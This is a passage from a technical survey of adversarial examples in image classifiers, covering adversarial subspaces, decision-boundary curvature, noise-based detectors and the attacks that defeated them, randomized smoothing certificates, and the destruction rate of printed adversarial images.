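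The extra directions transfer much less well than the gradient. Only 56% of them transferred between the fully connected networks and 15% between the convolutional ones. This is partly because the construction guarantees that every direction has a positive cosine with the source model's gradient, but not with the target's. If the two gradients have a cosine of $c$, the $k$ directions have an average cosine of $c/\sqrt{k}$ with the target's gradient, and the cosine for individual directions can be much lower or even negative.

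A few very vulnerable images may also inflate the averages. The most vulnerable had over 200 directions. Elsewhere in the paper, Tramèr and colleagues found that a similar network's boundary lay 1.64 away on average along the gradient. The flat formula gives nine directions at that distance, not 44. But the formula divides by the square of the distance, so the average count can be far larger than the count at the average distance. An image 0.5 from the boundary has 100 directions and one 2.5 away has four. Their average is 52, but an image at their average distance of 1.5 would have 11.

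Their other search methods found far fewer directions. One solved for small perturbations within the region around each image where the network is exactly linear. It found 2.58 directions per image, and for 70% of the images none of them transferred. On DREBIN, a collection of Android programs that the classifier checks for malware, the team split the most influential yes-or-no features into separate groups of at most ten and flipped one group at a time. This gave an average of 42 independent perturbations per program, of which 22 transferred.

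### A cone inside the subspace

The word "subspace" suggests that every direction in the spanned space is adversarial. That can't be so while the straight-line approximation holds, because reversing an adversarial direction lowers the loss. Any point at full budget in the spanned space is a mixture $\varepsilon\,(c_1 r_1 + \dots + c_k r_k)$, where the squares of the weights $c_i$ add up to 1. For directions built as above, its cosine with the gradient is

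$$\frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_k}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

If no weight is negative, the weights sum to at least 1, so the mixture is at least as closely aligned with the gradient as each single direction is. These mixtures form a cone around the gradient and should all work. If the signs are random, the sum is negative half the time, and for large $k$ it exceeds 1 only about 16% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues say they sampled at random in the spanned space, at a length of 5, but do not mention the signs of the coefficients. One would expect their 99% success on the source model if they sampled from a cone. It is hard to explain if the signs were random, unless the network is far from linear at that distance.

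If the random points did come from a cone, the test was also easy. A typical mixture of 44 directions with random positive weights has a cosine of about 0.8 with the gradient, five times the required value. Most of these points would then be slightly weakened versions of the ordinary gradient step. This is consistent with the transfer figures, which are 89% and 63% for the random points and 94% and 69% for a single direction.

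Another objection, from *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026), is that clipping the pixel values changes a perturbation's direction, so the directions that Tramèr and colleagues fed to their networks were no longer orthogonal. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly orthogonal. The 784 random directions that He and colleagues used on MNIST had the same problem.

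MNIST is a bad case because most of each picture is black, and clipping removes every change that would make a black pixel darker. On an entirely black picture, two unrelated Gaussian noise patterns are nearly orthogonal before clipping and about 71° apart after it. Vectors at 71° can still be independent, so the counts still have some value. But the lemma's limit no longer applies, and as the angles shrink, the method more often counts nearly the same direction twice.

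### Searching for the nearest boundary again and again

Paiton and colleagues enforced the pixel limits and orthogonality during the search. For each picture, their optimiser looked for the shortest perturbation that caused any wrong label, then the shortest one orthogonal to the first, then the shortest orthogonal to both, and so on, stopping at 50 directions. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, ten from each class. The search is greedy and approximate, so the distances it finds are upper limits on the true minimum distances.

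The experiment used two architectures, ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet. Each was trained once in the ordinary way and once with adversarial training, which adds adversarial images with their correct labels to the training data. The table shows how many of the 100 images had a boundary within a given L2 distance of the original, along the first and the tenth direction.

| L2 distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
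|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

The distance kept growing after the tenth direction, but sublinearly, and it grew most over the first few directions. For the adversarially trained network, the perturbations became visible at around the 20th direction. For the ordinary network, they were still hard to see at the 50th, where the search stopped, so 50 is not the total. The two architectures gave similar results, and the kind of training mattered much more.

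The greedy search found 50 orthogonal directions for every CIFAR-10 picture, so the network's boundaries must bend. With a single flat boundary, the first direction would be the shortest route to it, and every direction orthogonal to that one would run parallel to the boundary. A linear classifier for CIFAR-10's ten classes has nine boundaries between the correct class and the others, so a greedy search would find at most nine directions, apart from small effects of the pixel limits. Tramèr and colleagues had encountered the flat case on MNIST. One of their methods also took the best direction first, but it used an approximation at the original picture instead of the real network, and it found exactly one direction per image.

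Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature directly. A boundary in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures, one for each independent direction in which it can bend. A flat surface has a curvature of zero, and a sphere of radius 10 has a curvature of 0.1 everywhere. The calculation only works for smooth networks, so they replaced the usual piecewise linear units with smooth ones. They examined ten boundary points for each of 50 images.

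The decision boundary curved inwards in some directions and outwards in others at every boundary point. Boundaries crossed by adversarial perturbations were more curved than those between two ordinary test pictures, and they curved more within the adversarial subspace than within random subspaces. Adversarial training flattened both kinds of boundary. It also made the mix of wrong labels around the pictures more even in eight of the ten classes on ResNet-50, but in only six on the WideResNet. Curvatures from earlier papers may not be comparable, because one older formula had an average error of about 150,000 on a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, where the correct curvature is 0.1.

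To find out what lies between the 50 directions, they drew 100 random mixtures in each subspace, with both positive and negative weights, and followed each one until the label changed. The distances grew smoothly as they added dimensions, which they take as evidence of large, continuous adversarial subspaces close to the image. However, they counted a boundary only if the pixel values were still valid there, which was true of as few as 40% of the mixtures for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The excluded mixtures are likely to be those with the most distant boundaries, so the averages make the subspaces look more uniformly adversarial than they are.

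The results were weaker on MNIST. The search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the digits. For the ordinary network, 90% of the mixtures in six-dimensional subspaces left the valid range before the label changed.

### The spread of a whole class

Another question is how much of image space a network assigns to a class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a class region as all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They sample the region by starting from uniform random noise and following the gradient uphill until the probability passes 0.9.

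They estimate the dimension of the region from the spread of a million such samples. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$-th principal axis, the participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Three equal variances, with the rest zero, give a participation ratio of 3. Variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2, because nearly all the spread is along one axis.

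For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the class regions had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The natural pictures in a class had about 10, or about 20 by a second estimator based on distances between neighbouring samples. On ImageNet, the figure for the network's class regions was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural pictures. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the class regions fill so much of the space that every picture lies close to all of them, and that this is why adversarial images exist.

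The figure of 3,060 says less about the shape of a region than it seems to. As these networks are continuous, every image in a class region sits inside a small ball of others, so the region has all 3,072 dimensions for any network, robust or not. The participation ratio measures how widely the samples are scattered, and the samples began as noise. A million images of pure uniform noise would themselves give

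$$\frac{3072}{1 + 3072/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 3{,}063,$$

and the same calculation for ImageNet gives about 130,800. The ordinary networks' samples are as scattered as the noise they started from, presumably because they hardly had to move. That is still a striking fact about these networks, since it means that nearly any noise image is a short step from any class. But it does not tell us what share of the space each class fills.

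The main test compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. The more attacks a network withstood, the lower the participation ratio of its class regions, down to about 250 for the most robust. The squared distance from a noise image to the region rose with robustness, from near zero to about 600. These two findings are linked, because a sample that moves only a short way keeps the scatter of the noise. A check that started from natural images provides better support. The distances were slightly shorter but ranked the networks in the same order.

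Some samples from the most robust networks looked like real objects. In one network that still classified 71% of the test pictures correctly under attack, the samples for deer, dog and horse were recognisable, with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140. Samples from networks with much higher ratios looked like noise. This pattern fits the paper's theory, but it would also appear if adversarial training made networks robust in some other way and narrowed the class regions as a side effect.

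They also offer a simplified model in which a class region is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$. Each of the $D - d$ dimensions the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random point. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The attacks in the RobustBench test change each pixel value by at most 8/255, which limits the squared distance to about 3. The model therefore reproduces the trend, but even with a full-dimensional ellipsoid, the typical point is about four times too far away, in distance, for an attack to succeed.

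These dimensions are not interchangeable, because they can give different correct answers for the same flat boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, an image at distance 1 from the boundary and an L2 budget of 5, the lemma of Tramèr and colleagues gives 25 adversarial directions, while the greedy search of Paiton and colleagues would find one. The class region on the other side of the boundary takes up a large part of the space, so its participation ratio would be close to the number of pixel values.

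### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tried to describe adversarial regions through the distances from an image to its neighbours. The idea is that in $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius grows like the radius to the power $d$. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours in a sample, in increasing order, the estimate is

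$$\hat d(x) = \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}.$$

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimated local dimension of 1.7. Four at 3.6, 3.8, 3.9 and 4 give 22, because in many dimensions nearly all the neighbours are near the outer edge. Ma and colleagues computed this estimate at each layer of a network, using the layer's internal values instead of the pixels, and trained a detector on the results. The detector separated adversarial images from normal and noisy ones well for five attacks.

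*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found that this success depended on how far past the boundary the attack went. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a confidence setting, which is the minimum margin by which the wrong label's score must exceed the others. Ma and colleagues had trained their detector on images made with this setting at zero. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of zero-confidence images but only 43% of those at a confidence of 20, even when Lu and colleagues retrained it at that setting. Training it on five confidence levels together made it worse, and it caught under 45% at every level. It also caught only 43% of zero-confidence images from one version of EAD, a related attack that also penalises the sum of absolute pixel changes.

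The next test used images made on a different network. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged just 1% of the zero-confidence Carlini–Wagner images, but this figure is misleading because the target model classified 96% of them correctly. MNIST gives a fairer test because EAD images at a confidence of 40 fooled the target 98% of the time. The detector flagged about 31% of those images. Local intrinsic dimensionality therefore picks up traces of particular attacks and is a poor guide to the regions that matter most for transfer.

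### More pixels, more directions

Photographs have far more pixels than MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, and the number of pixels affects the number of independent adversarial directions. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same images to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained separate networks at each size. They used three collections: vegetable seeds, food, and pictures from ten image generators, where the task was to name the generator. For each network, they measured how much distortion an iterative attack needed to succeed on 90% of the images.

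Between the smallest and the largest picture size, the L2 length of the perturbation needed to fool the most robust network grew from about 2.0 to 5.2 for food and from 0.9 to 1.2 for the generated pictures. The mean squared error per pixel value fell about sixfold for food and over twentyfold for the generated pictures, because the large pictures have 39 times as many pixel values. For some undefended networks the L2 length fell too, by about half for a ResNet-50 on the generated pictures.

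The error per pixel value is still the right measure for an attacker limited by what a person can see. If the budget per pixel value stays fixed, $(\varepsilon/m)^2$ is the allowed squared error divided by the required squared error. The flat-boundary formula therefore gives six to twenty times as many orthogonal adversarial directions when the required squared error drops sixfold to twentyfold.

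It is less clear why this happens. Several theorems derive the existence of adversarial images from high-dimensional geometry alone, but assume that each class is spread fairly evenly through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class of photographs occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. With their estimates, the best-known of these theorems gives a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial image, which is uninformative because probabilities are never negative. The researchers leave open whether the cause lies in the data or in the networks.

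### Do many attacks use the same few directions?

Attackers who rely on transfer may use far fewer adversarial directions than an image has. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (*PUBDEF*, 2023) ran 11 attack algorithms on 24 public source models, producing 264 perturbations for each image. They sorted the source models into four groups by training method: ordinary training, adversarial training with an L-infinity budget, adversarial training with an L2 budget, and training against image corruptions such as blur.

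On CIFAR-10, two perturbations of the same picture had an average cosine of 0.23 if both came from the L-infinity group and 0.24 if both came from the L2 group. This overlap is far above chance, since unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. It is still far from complete, because if every pair had a cosine of 0.23, a single shared direction would account for just under a quarter of each perturbation's squared length. Some overlap is unsurprising because each group includes different algorithms run on the same source model.

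A principal component analysis, which looks for the few axes that capture most of the variation, supported this finding with evidence of a low-dimensional subspace for the two adversarially trained groups. The perturbations from the ordinary and corruption-trained models were less alike.

A defence by Sitawarin and colleagues gives indirect evidence that attacks share structure. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist one attack algorithm on four source models, one from each group. It kept 90.3% accuracy against those four attacks and 88.6% against the worst of all 264. Training against all 24 source models improved this by only about one percentage point, whereas leaving out the L2 or the corruption-trained model lowered it by around 30. They suspect that transferable perturbations have a low-dimensional structure, and training against four attacks would hardly have protected the network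 so well if each attack had used its own directions. Yet the network's accuracy fell to zero when they attacked it using its own gradients, so it still had adversarial directions around essentially every image, even though it resisted most perturbations that transfer from public models.

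## Why does random noise seldom create an adversarial image, and when does it undo one?

Paiton and colleagues found 50 orthogonal adversarial directions around every CIFAR-10 image they searched, yet random noise of the same size rarely changes a label. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, including the shortest path from an image to the decision boundary.

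### Most of a random step goes sideways

If we turn the coordinate axes so that the first points straight at the boundary, a random step's first coordinate is its movement towards or away from the boundary. For a step of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the squares of the coordinates add up to 1. A random step favours no axis, so each square averages $1/d$ and the first coordinate is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. That is 1/28 of the step for MNIST's 784 pixel values, 1/55 for CIFAR-10 and 1/388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. Random noise therefore has to be about $r\sqrt{d}$ long to reach a flat boundary at distance $r$.

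Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this for linear classifiers and extended it to what they call semi-random noise. They pick a subspace of $m$ dimensions at random, then look for the shortest perturbation inside it that changes the label. If $r^*$ is the shortest perturbation of any kind and $r_S$ the shortest one in the subspace, then

$$\|r_S\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|_2.$$

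A random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional image space contains on average a share $m/d$ of the squared length of any fixed vector. A step inside it can therefore point only partly towards the boundary, and has to be longer by a factor of $\sqrt{d/m}$ to reach it. The factor is 1 when the attacker can use every dimension ($m = d$) and $\sqrt{d}$ when the attacker can move only along one random line ($m = 1$). An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one, which may still be invisible in a photograph.

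For a single random line, $\sqrt{d}$ is only a rough estimate. If the boundary is flat, half of all lines cross it only beyond $1.5\sqrt{d}$ times the shortest distance, and one in twenty crosses it only beyond $16\sqrt{d}$ times that distance, because it runs nearly parallel to the boundary. The approximation becomes accurate when $m$ reaches a few hundred.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the theorem for them comes with a condition. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from either side. If the largest ball that fits at the tightest spot has radius $q$, the curvature $\kappa$ is $1/q$. For a boundary at distance $r$ from the image, they require

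$$\kappa\, r \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

where $\zeta$ is close to 1 when $m$ is large. The ratio of $\|r_S\|$ to $\|r^*\|$ then lies between 0.875 and 1.45 times $\sqrt{d/m}$ with high probability, apart from correction factors that also approach 1. The condition applies separately to the boundary between the predicted class and each nearby rival. It could not apply to the whole decision boundary, which has sharp corners where two such boundaries meet, even in a linear classifier.

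This condition is demanding. For $m = d/100$, the ball's radius must be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary, and for a single random line on CIFAR-10 it must be over 15,000 times that distance. Fawzi and colleagues could not compute $\kappa$ for real networks, so they drew two-dimensional sections of the boundaries. In these sections the boundaries looked nearly flat away from the corners, and the curvature they estimated from them met the condition for $m = d/1000$.

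They also tested the prediction directly on four networks, one each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per network. In subspaces with between 1/100 and 1/4 of the full dimension, the average length of the perturbation was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length. The smallest of these subspaces still had about eight dimensions on MNIST and 1,500 on ImageNet, so the agreement is little evidence about single random lines. In one illustration, three different perturbations each make a network label a photograph of a cauliflower "artichoke". The purely random one is plainly visible, and the one from a ten-dimensional subspace is much less visible. In another, they built a subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and found an imperceptible mixture of these words that changed the label to "pineapple".

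### The return trip

The same geometry applies to an image that is already adversarial. Suppose it lies at depth $h$ beyond a flat boundary, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. The part of the noise that points back across the boundary is itself Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. The correct label returns only if that part exceeds $h$, so

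$$P(\text{label restored}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{h}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $t$. However strong the noise, this never rises above one half.

The number of pixels matters when we measure noise by its total length, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Noise as long as the adversarial perturbation moves an MNIST image only about 1/28 of that length along the normal, the line perpendicular to the boundary. For OverFeat, which has 146,523 inputs, the fraction is 1/383. If an attack stops past the boundary by 1% of the perturbation's length, the formula gives a 39% chance that the noise restores an MNIST image and less than one chance in 10,000 that it restores an OverFeat image. Even noise 5.7 times as long as the perturbation, the strongest that Tabacof and Valle used, would restore the OverFeat image only a quarter of the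 time. An image can therefore stay adversarial under strong noise even when it is very close to a nearly flat boundary, so surviving noise does not by itself show that the image lies in a thick region.

For symmetric noise to restore the correct label more than half the time, the boundary must bend, as it evidently did in He and colleagues' voting experiment. Very little bending is enough. Let the wrong-label region be a ball of radius $R$, with the image at depth $h$ inside it, and add noise of length $L$. Nearly all of the noise is sideways, and by Pythagoras' theorem a sideways step takes a point near the surface about $L^2/2R$ further from the centre. The chance of leaving the ball is roughly

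$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{L^2/2R - h}{\sigma}\right).$$

The table applies this formula to the same example, with noise as long as the perturbation and a depth of 1% of that length.

| Shape of the wrong-label region | Noisy copies that leave it, 784 inputs | Noisy copies that leave it, 146,523 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary | 39% | under 0.01% |
| Ball, radius 100 times the perturbation | 44% | 3% |
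| Ball, radius 25 times the perturbation | 61% | over 99.9% |

With OverFeat's inputs, the curvature of a ball whose radius is 25 times the perturbation's length completely changes the outcome, even though the ball's surface would look almost flat on a two-dimensional map around the image. Sideways steps in thousands of directions each have a small effect, and these effects add up instead of cancelling. This may explain the all-or-nothing results of Tabacof and Valle's ImageNet probes, although the slight brightness shift in their noise could also be the cause.

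### Which way the boundary bends

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this curvature in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), published the next year as *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*. For two networks and 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, they found the point on the decision boundary nearest each picture and computed the curvature there in every direction. The boundary was almost flat in most directions. In the rest it curved both ways, as Paiton and colleagues later found too, but the curvatures were negative on balance. In Fawzi and colleagues' sign convention, this means that the wrong-label region bulges towards the picture, like the ball in the example above, so a sideways step from the boundary point tends to lead back into the picture's own class.

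The average curvature has the opposite sign when viewed from an adversarial image just across the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues used this difference to build a detector that needs no adversarial images for training. It takes random directions, measures how the difference between two class scores bends along each, and averages the results over directions and rival classes. To save computation, it takes these measurements at the image itself instead of searching for the nearest boundary point.

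On CIFAR-10, the sign of the average curvature correctly identified 97% of original images and 96% of perturbed ones for one network, and 94% and 93% for the other. On ImageNet, detection was over 95% accurate for GoogLeNet. The rival class with the strongest positive curvature matched the original label for 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

All these perturbations came from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest route to a boundary. When Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the perturbations by two or five, detection became less accurate, as expected, since an image further from the boundary carries less information about how the boundary bends.

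Different pictures shared some of the same strongly curved directions. The researchers extracted 200 shared directions from 100 training pictures. Noise within the space spanned by these directions changed many more labels than equally long noise perpendicular to it. The 200 directions are only 6.5% of CIFAR-10's dimensions, so they hold about 6.5% of the squared length of ordinary noise, but they held 41% of the squared length of adversarial perturbations for one network and 36% for the other. Random noise is therefore weak partly because most of it lies in directions that hardly affect the network's output.

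### Noise as a detector, and the attacks that answered it

If the correct class surrounds an adversarial image, adding noise should raise that class's score even when it does not restore the label. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a test on this effect. For an image that the network labels $y$, they subtract the score of $y$ from the score of every other class and measure how much noise raises each difference on average. They compare the results with those for clean training images, and flag the image if any difference has risen by more than a threshold.

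With a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of the images from an iterative attack on the best network and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean images. On five ImageNet networks, with a limit of 2/255, it caught at least 99.6% of attack images. A second classifier, trained on the changes in score, then recovered the correct label for most of the CIFAR-10 attack images, which raised the best network's accuracy under attack from 2.6% to 92.7%.

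As Roth and colleagues increased the noise added to adversarial images, the probability of the correct class rose faster than that of any other class, but on average it never became the highest. The adversarial images were on average farther from the nearest decision boundary than natural images were (0.37 versus 0.27), so unusual closeness to a boundary does not explain why the test worked. When the researchers averaged the network's output over many two-dimensional sections, the adversarial image lay in a cone-shaped region with the correct class on both sides.

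Roth and colleagues also tried an attack that took the noise into account, and their test still caught 71% of its images on the best network. The following year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reduced that detection rate to zero with the same limit on perturbation size. They defeated thirteen published defences in that paper, including this one.

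The test statistic can be split into two parts. One is large if noise often moves the image to another class, and the other is large if the network is unusually confident without noise. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation stops near the boundary, so its images score high on the first part. An iterative attack that keeps raising the loss makes the network too confident, so its images score high on the second. Averaging the attack over noisy copies, as Roth and colleagues had done, fixes the first problem but not the second.

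Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector flagged only 17% of the images, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged the matching objective over noisy copies, the detector flagged none of the altered images, though it still flagged some clean ones. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) had independently presented a very similar attack.

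So some adversarial images within the usual budget react to noise much as ordinary pictures do. The detector relied on an instability that comes from where standard attacks stop, and an attacker can stop elsewhere. This evidence concerns ordinarily trained networks. Matching the scores of another picture is harder on an adversarially trained network, and Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the detector would work there.

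### What errors in noise reveal about distance

The flat-boundary formula also works in reverse. If noise makes a classifier err on some fraction of copies of a clean picture, that fraction gives the distance to the boundary. Nicolas Ford and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, write the distance as

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the error rate in noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. With an error rate of 1% and $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10, a typical sample of that noise has length 5.54, about 24 times as far. A classifier that copes with 99% of large random changes can thus still fail after a tiny deliberate one.

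To compare real networks with this formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate on each test image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most distances were close to the value the formula gives for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network differed most from the formula, with errors farther away than the flat-boundary value. PGD may miss the nearest error, so the measured distances are upper limits on the true distances.

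The formula is less reliable for a single wrong label. For one panda photograph, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a boundary with that class at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack reached it at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found a boundary with "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away.

A stronger result needs no assumption about the network, but it concerns the noisy copies instead of the clean picture. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if the error rate is $\mu$, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For the same error rate, no error region keeps the noisy copies further away than a half-space does. With 1% errors at $\sigma = 0.1$, half the noisy copies must have an error within 0.23. The five networks in the study were already close to this limit, so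 they could not move errors much further from noisy images without making fewer errors in noise.

Training a network to classify noisy images accurately is difficult in practice. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images until it correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training data, but it classified only 77.5% of test images correctly with the same noise. They also suggest measuring errors on noisy images as an easy check on new defences. Several published defences that only made gradients useless to an attacker, including JPEG compression and random resizing, did not improve accuracy on noisy images.

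The link between robustness to small adversarial perturbations and robustness to random noise can fail for clean images. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one but did no better in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to decision boundaries that are far from flat.

### From stability under noise to a guarantee

Region classification, the defence that He and colleagues had tested, takes a vote among random neighbours of an image but offers no proof that the result is safe. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, supplied a proof for a vote with Gaussian noise. Starting from any classifier $f$, they define a smoothed classifier $g$ that returns the label $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of the image:

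$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

If the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no perturbation with an L2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the answer of $g$. With two classes, this simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99% of the noisy copies come out as "cat", the answer is safe up to a distance of 1.16.

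The proof asks how badly $f$ could behave after the attacker moves the image by $\delta$, given only that $f$ answers "cat" with probability $p_A$ around the original. The worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier, the probability of "cat" falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Since such a classifier is possible, no larger radius can follow from the two probabilities alone. The guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius, including those that an attacker computes on another model. But it applies only to the vote, and $f$ on its own may still have errors much closer to the image.

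The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. For a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.25$, which gives noise of total length 97. An ordinary network performs badly on such noisy pictures, so they trained theirs on them. Later systems often remove the noise before classifying the picture, using a diffusion model, an image generator trained to reverse the addition of noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by training the classifier on pictures for which the diffusion model had misestimated the noise in especially damaging ways.

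Another approach, in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025), varies the noise strength across the picture. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that each method classified correctly with a guarantee up to the stated radius.

| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues | *Universal Asymmetric Randomization* |
|---|---|---|---|
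| 0.5 | 49% | 74% | 62% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% | 58% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% | 43% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet pictures, so their figures could easily be off by several points. Methods based on diffusion models still led in 2026. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reported better ImageNet results than every other kind of certified defence, but it did not beat the diffusion-based methods.

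The guaranteed distances are short compared with the perturbations most attacks use. A perturbation of L2 length 0.5, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each color value by about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale. An attack that changes every value by 16/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 24.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a method without this uncertainty, puts the rate of false guarantees at typically below 0.1% and describes even that as too high for security-critical uses. The sampling is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with 100,000 noisy copies per image takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics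 processor.

Sampling also limits the radius. With 10,000 copies and an allowed failure probability of 0.1%, as in Hedayatnia and colleagues' tests, even a unanimous vote certifies no more than about $3.2\sigma$. A large radius therefore needs strong noise, which destroys detail and lowers accuracy on pictures that needed only a small radius. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the noise level separately for each picture. They proved that the guarantee still holds if the level is constant throughout the certified ball. To ensure this, they use a second smoothed network to set the level and certify a radius within which it stays constant. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. On ImageNet, they report relative gains over earlier work of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, with about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

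## Which adversarial images survive printing, photographing and other changes?

An attacker who holds a printed picture up to a camera cannot control each pixel value in the resulting image. The printer shifts the colours, the lens blurs fine detail, and cropping and resizing mix neighbouring pixels. These changes differ from independent random noise, so the formulas for such noise cannot predict their effect. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues tested adversarial images that they had not designed to survive these changes, to see whether they would.

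### The destruction rate

Their measure, the destruction rate, is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after some change $T$. Let $C(X, y)$ be 1 if the classifier gives picture $X$ the label $y$ and 0 if it does not, and let $\overline{C} = 1 - C$. For $n$ pictures $X^k$ with true labels $y^k$, the rate is

$$d = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k, y^k)\;\overline{C}(X^k_{adv}, y^k)\;C(T(X^k_{adv}), y^k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k, y^k)\;\overline{C}(X^k_{adv}, y^k)}.$$

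Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 clean pictures correctly, and an attack fools it on 50 of those 80. If 20 of the 50 get their correct label back after printing and photographing, the destruction rate is 20/50, or 40%. The rate excludes the 20 pictures that the classifier got wrong from the start and the 30 on which the attack failed. An image that moves from one wrong label to another counts as a survivor, even if the attacker wanted the first label.

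### From screen to paper and back

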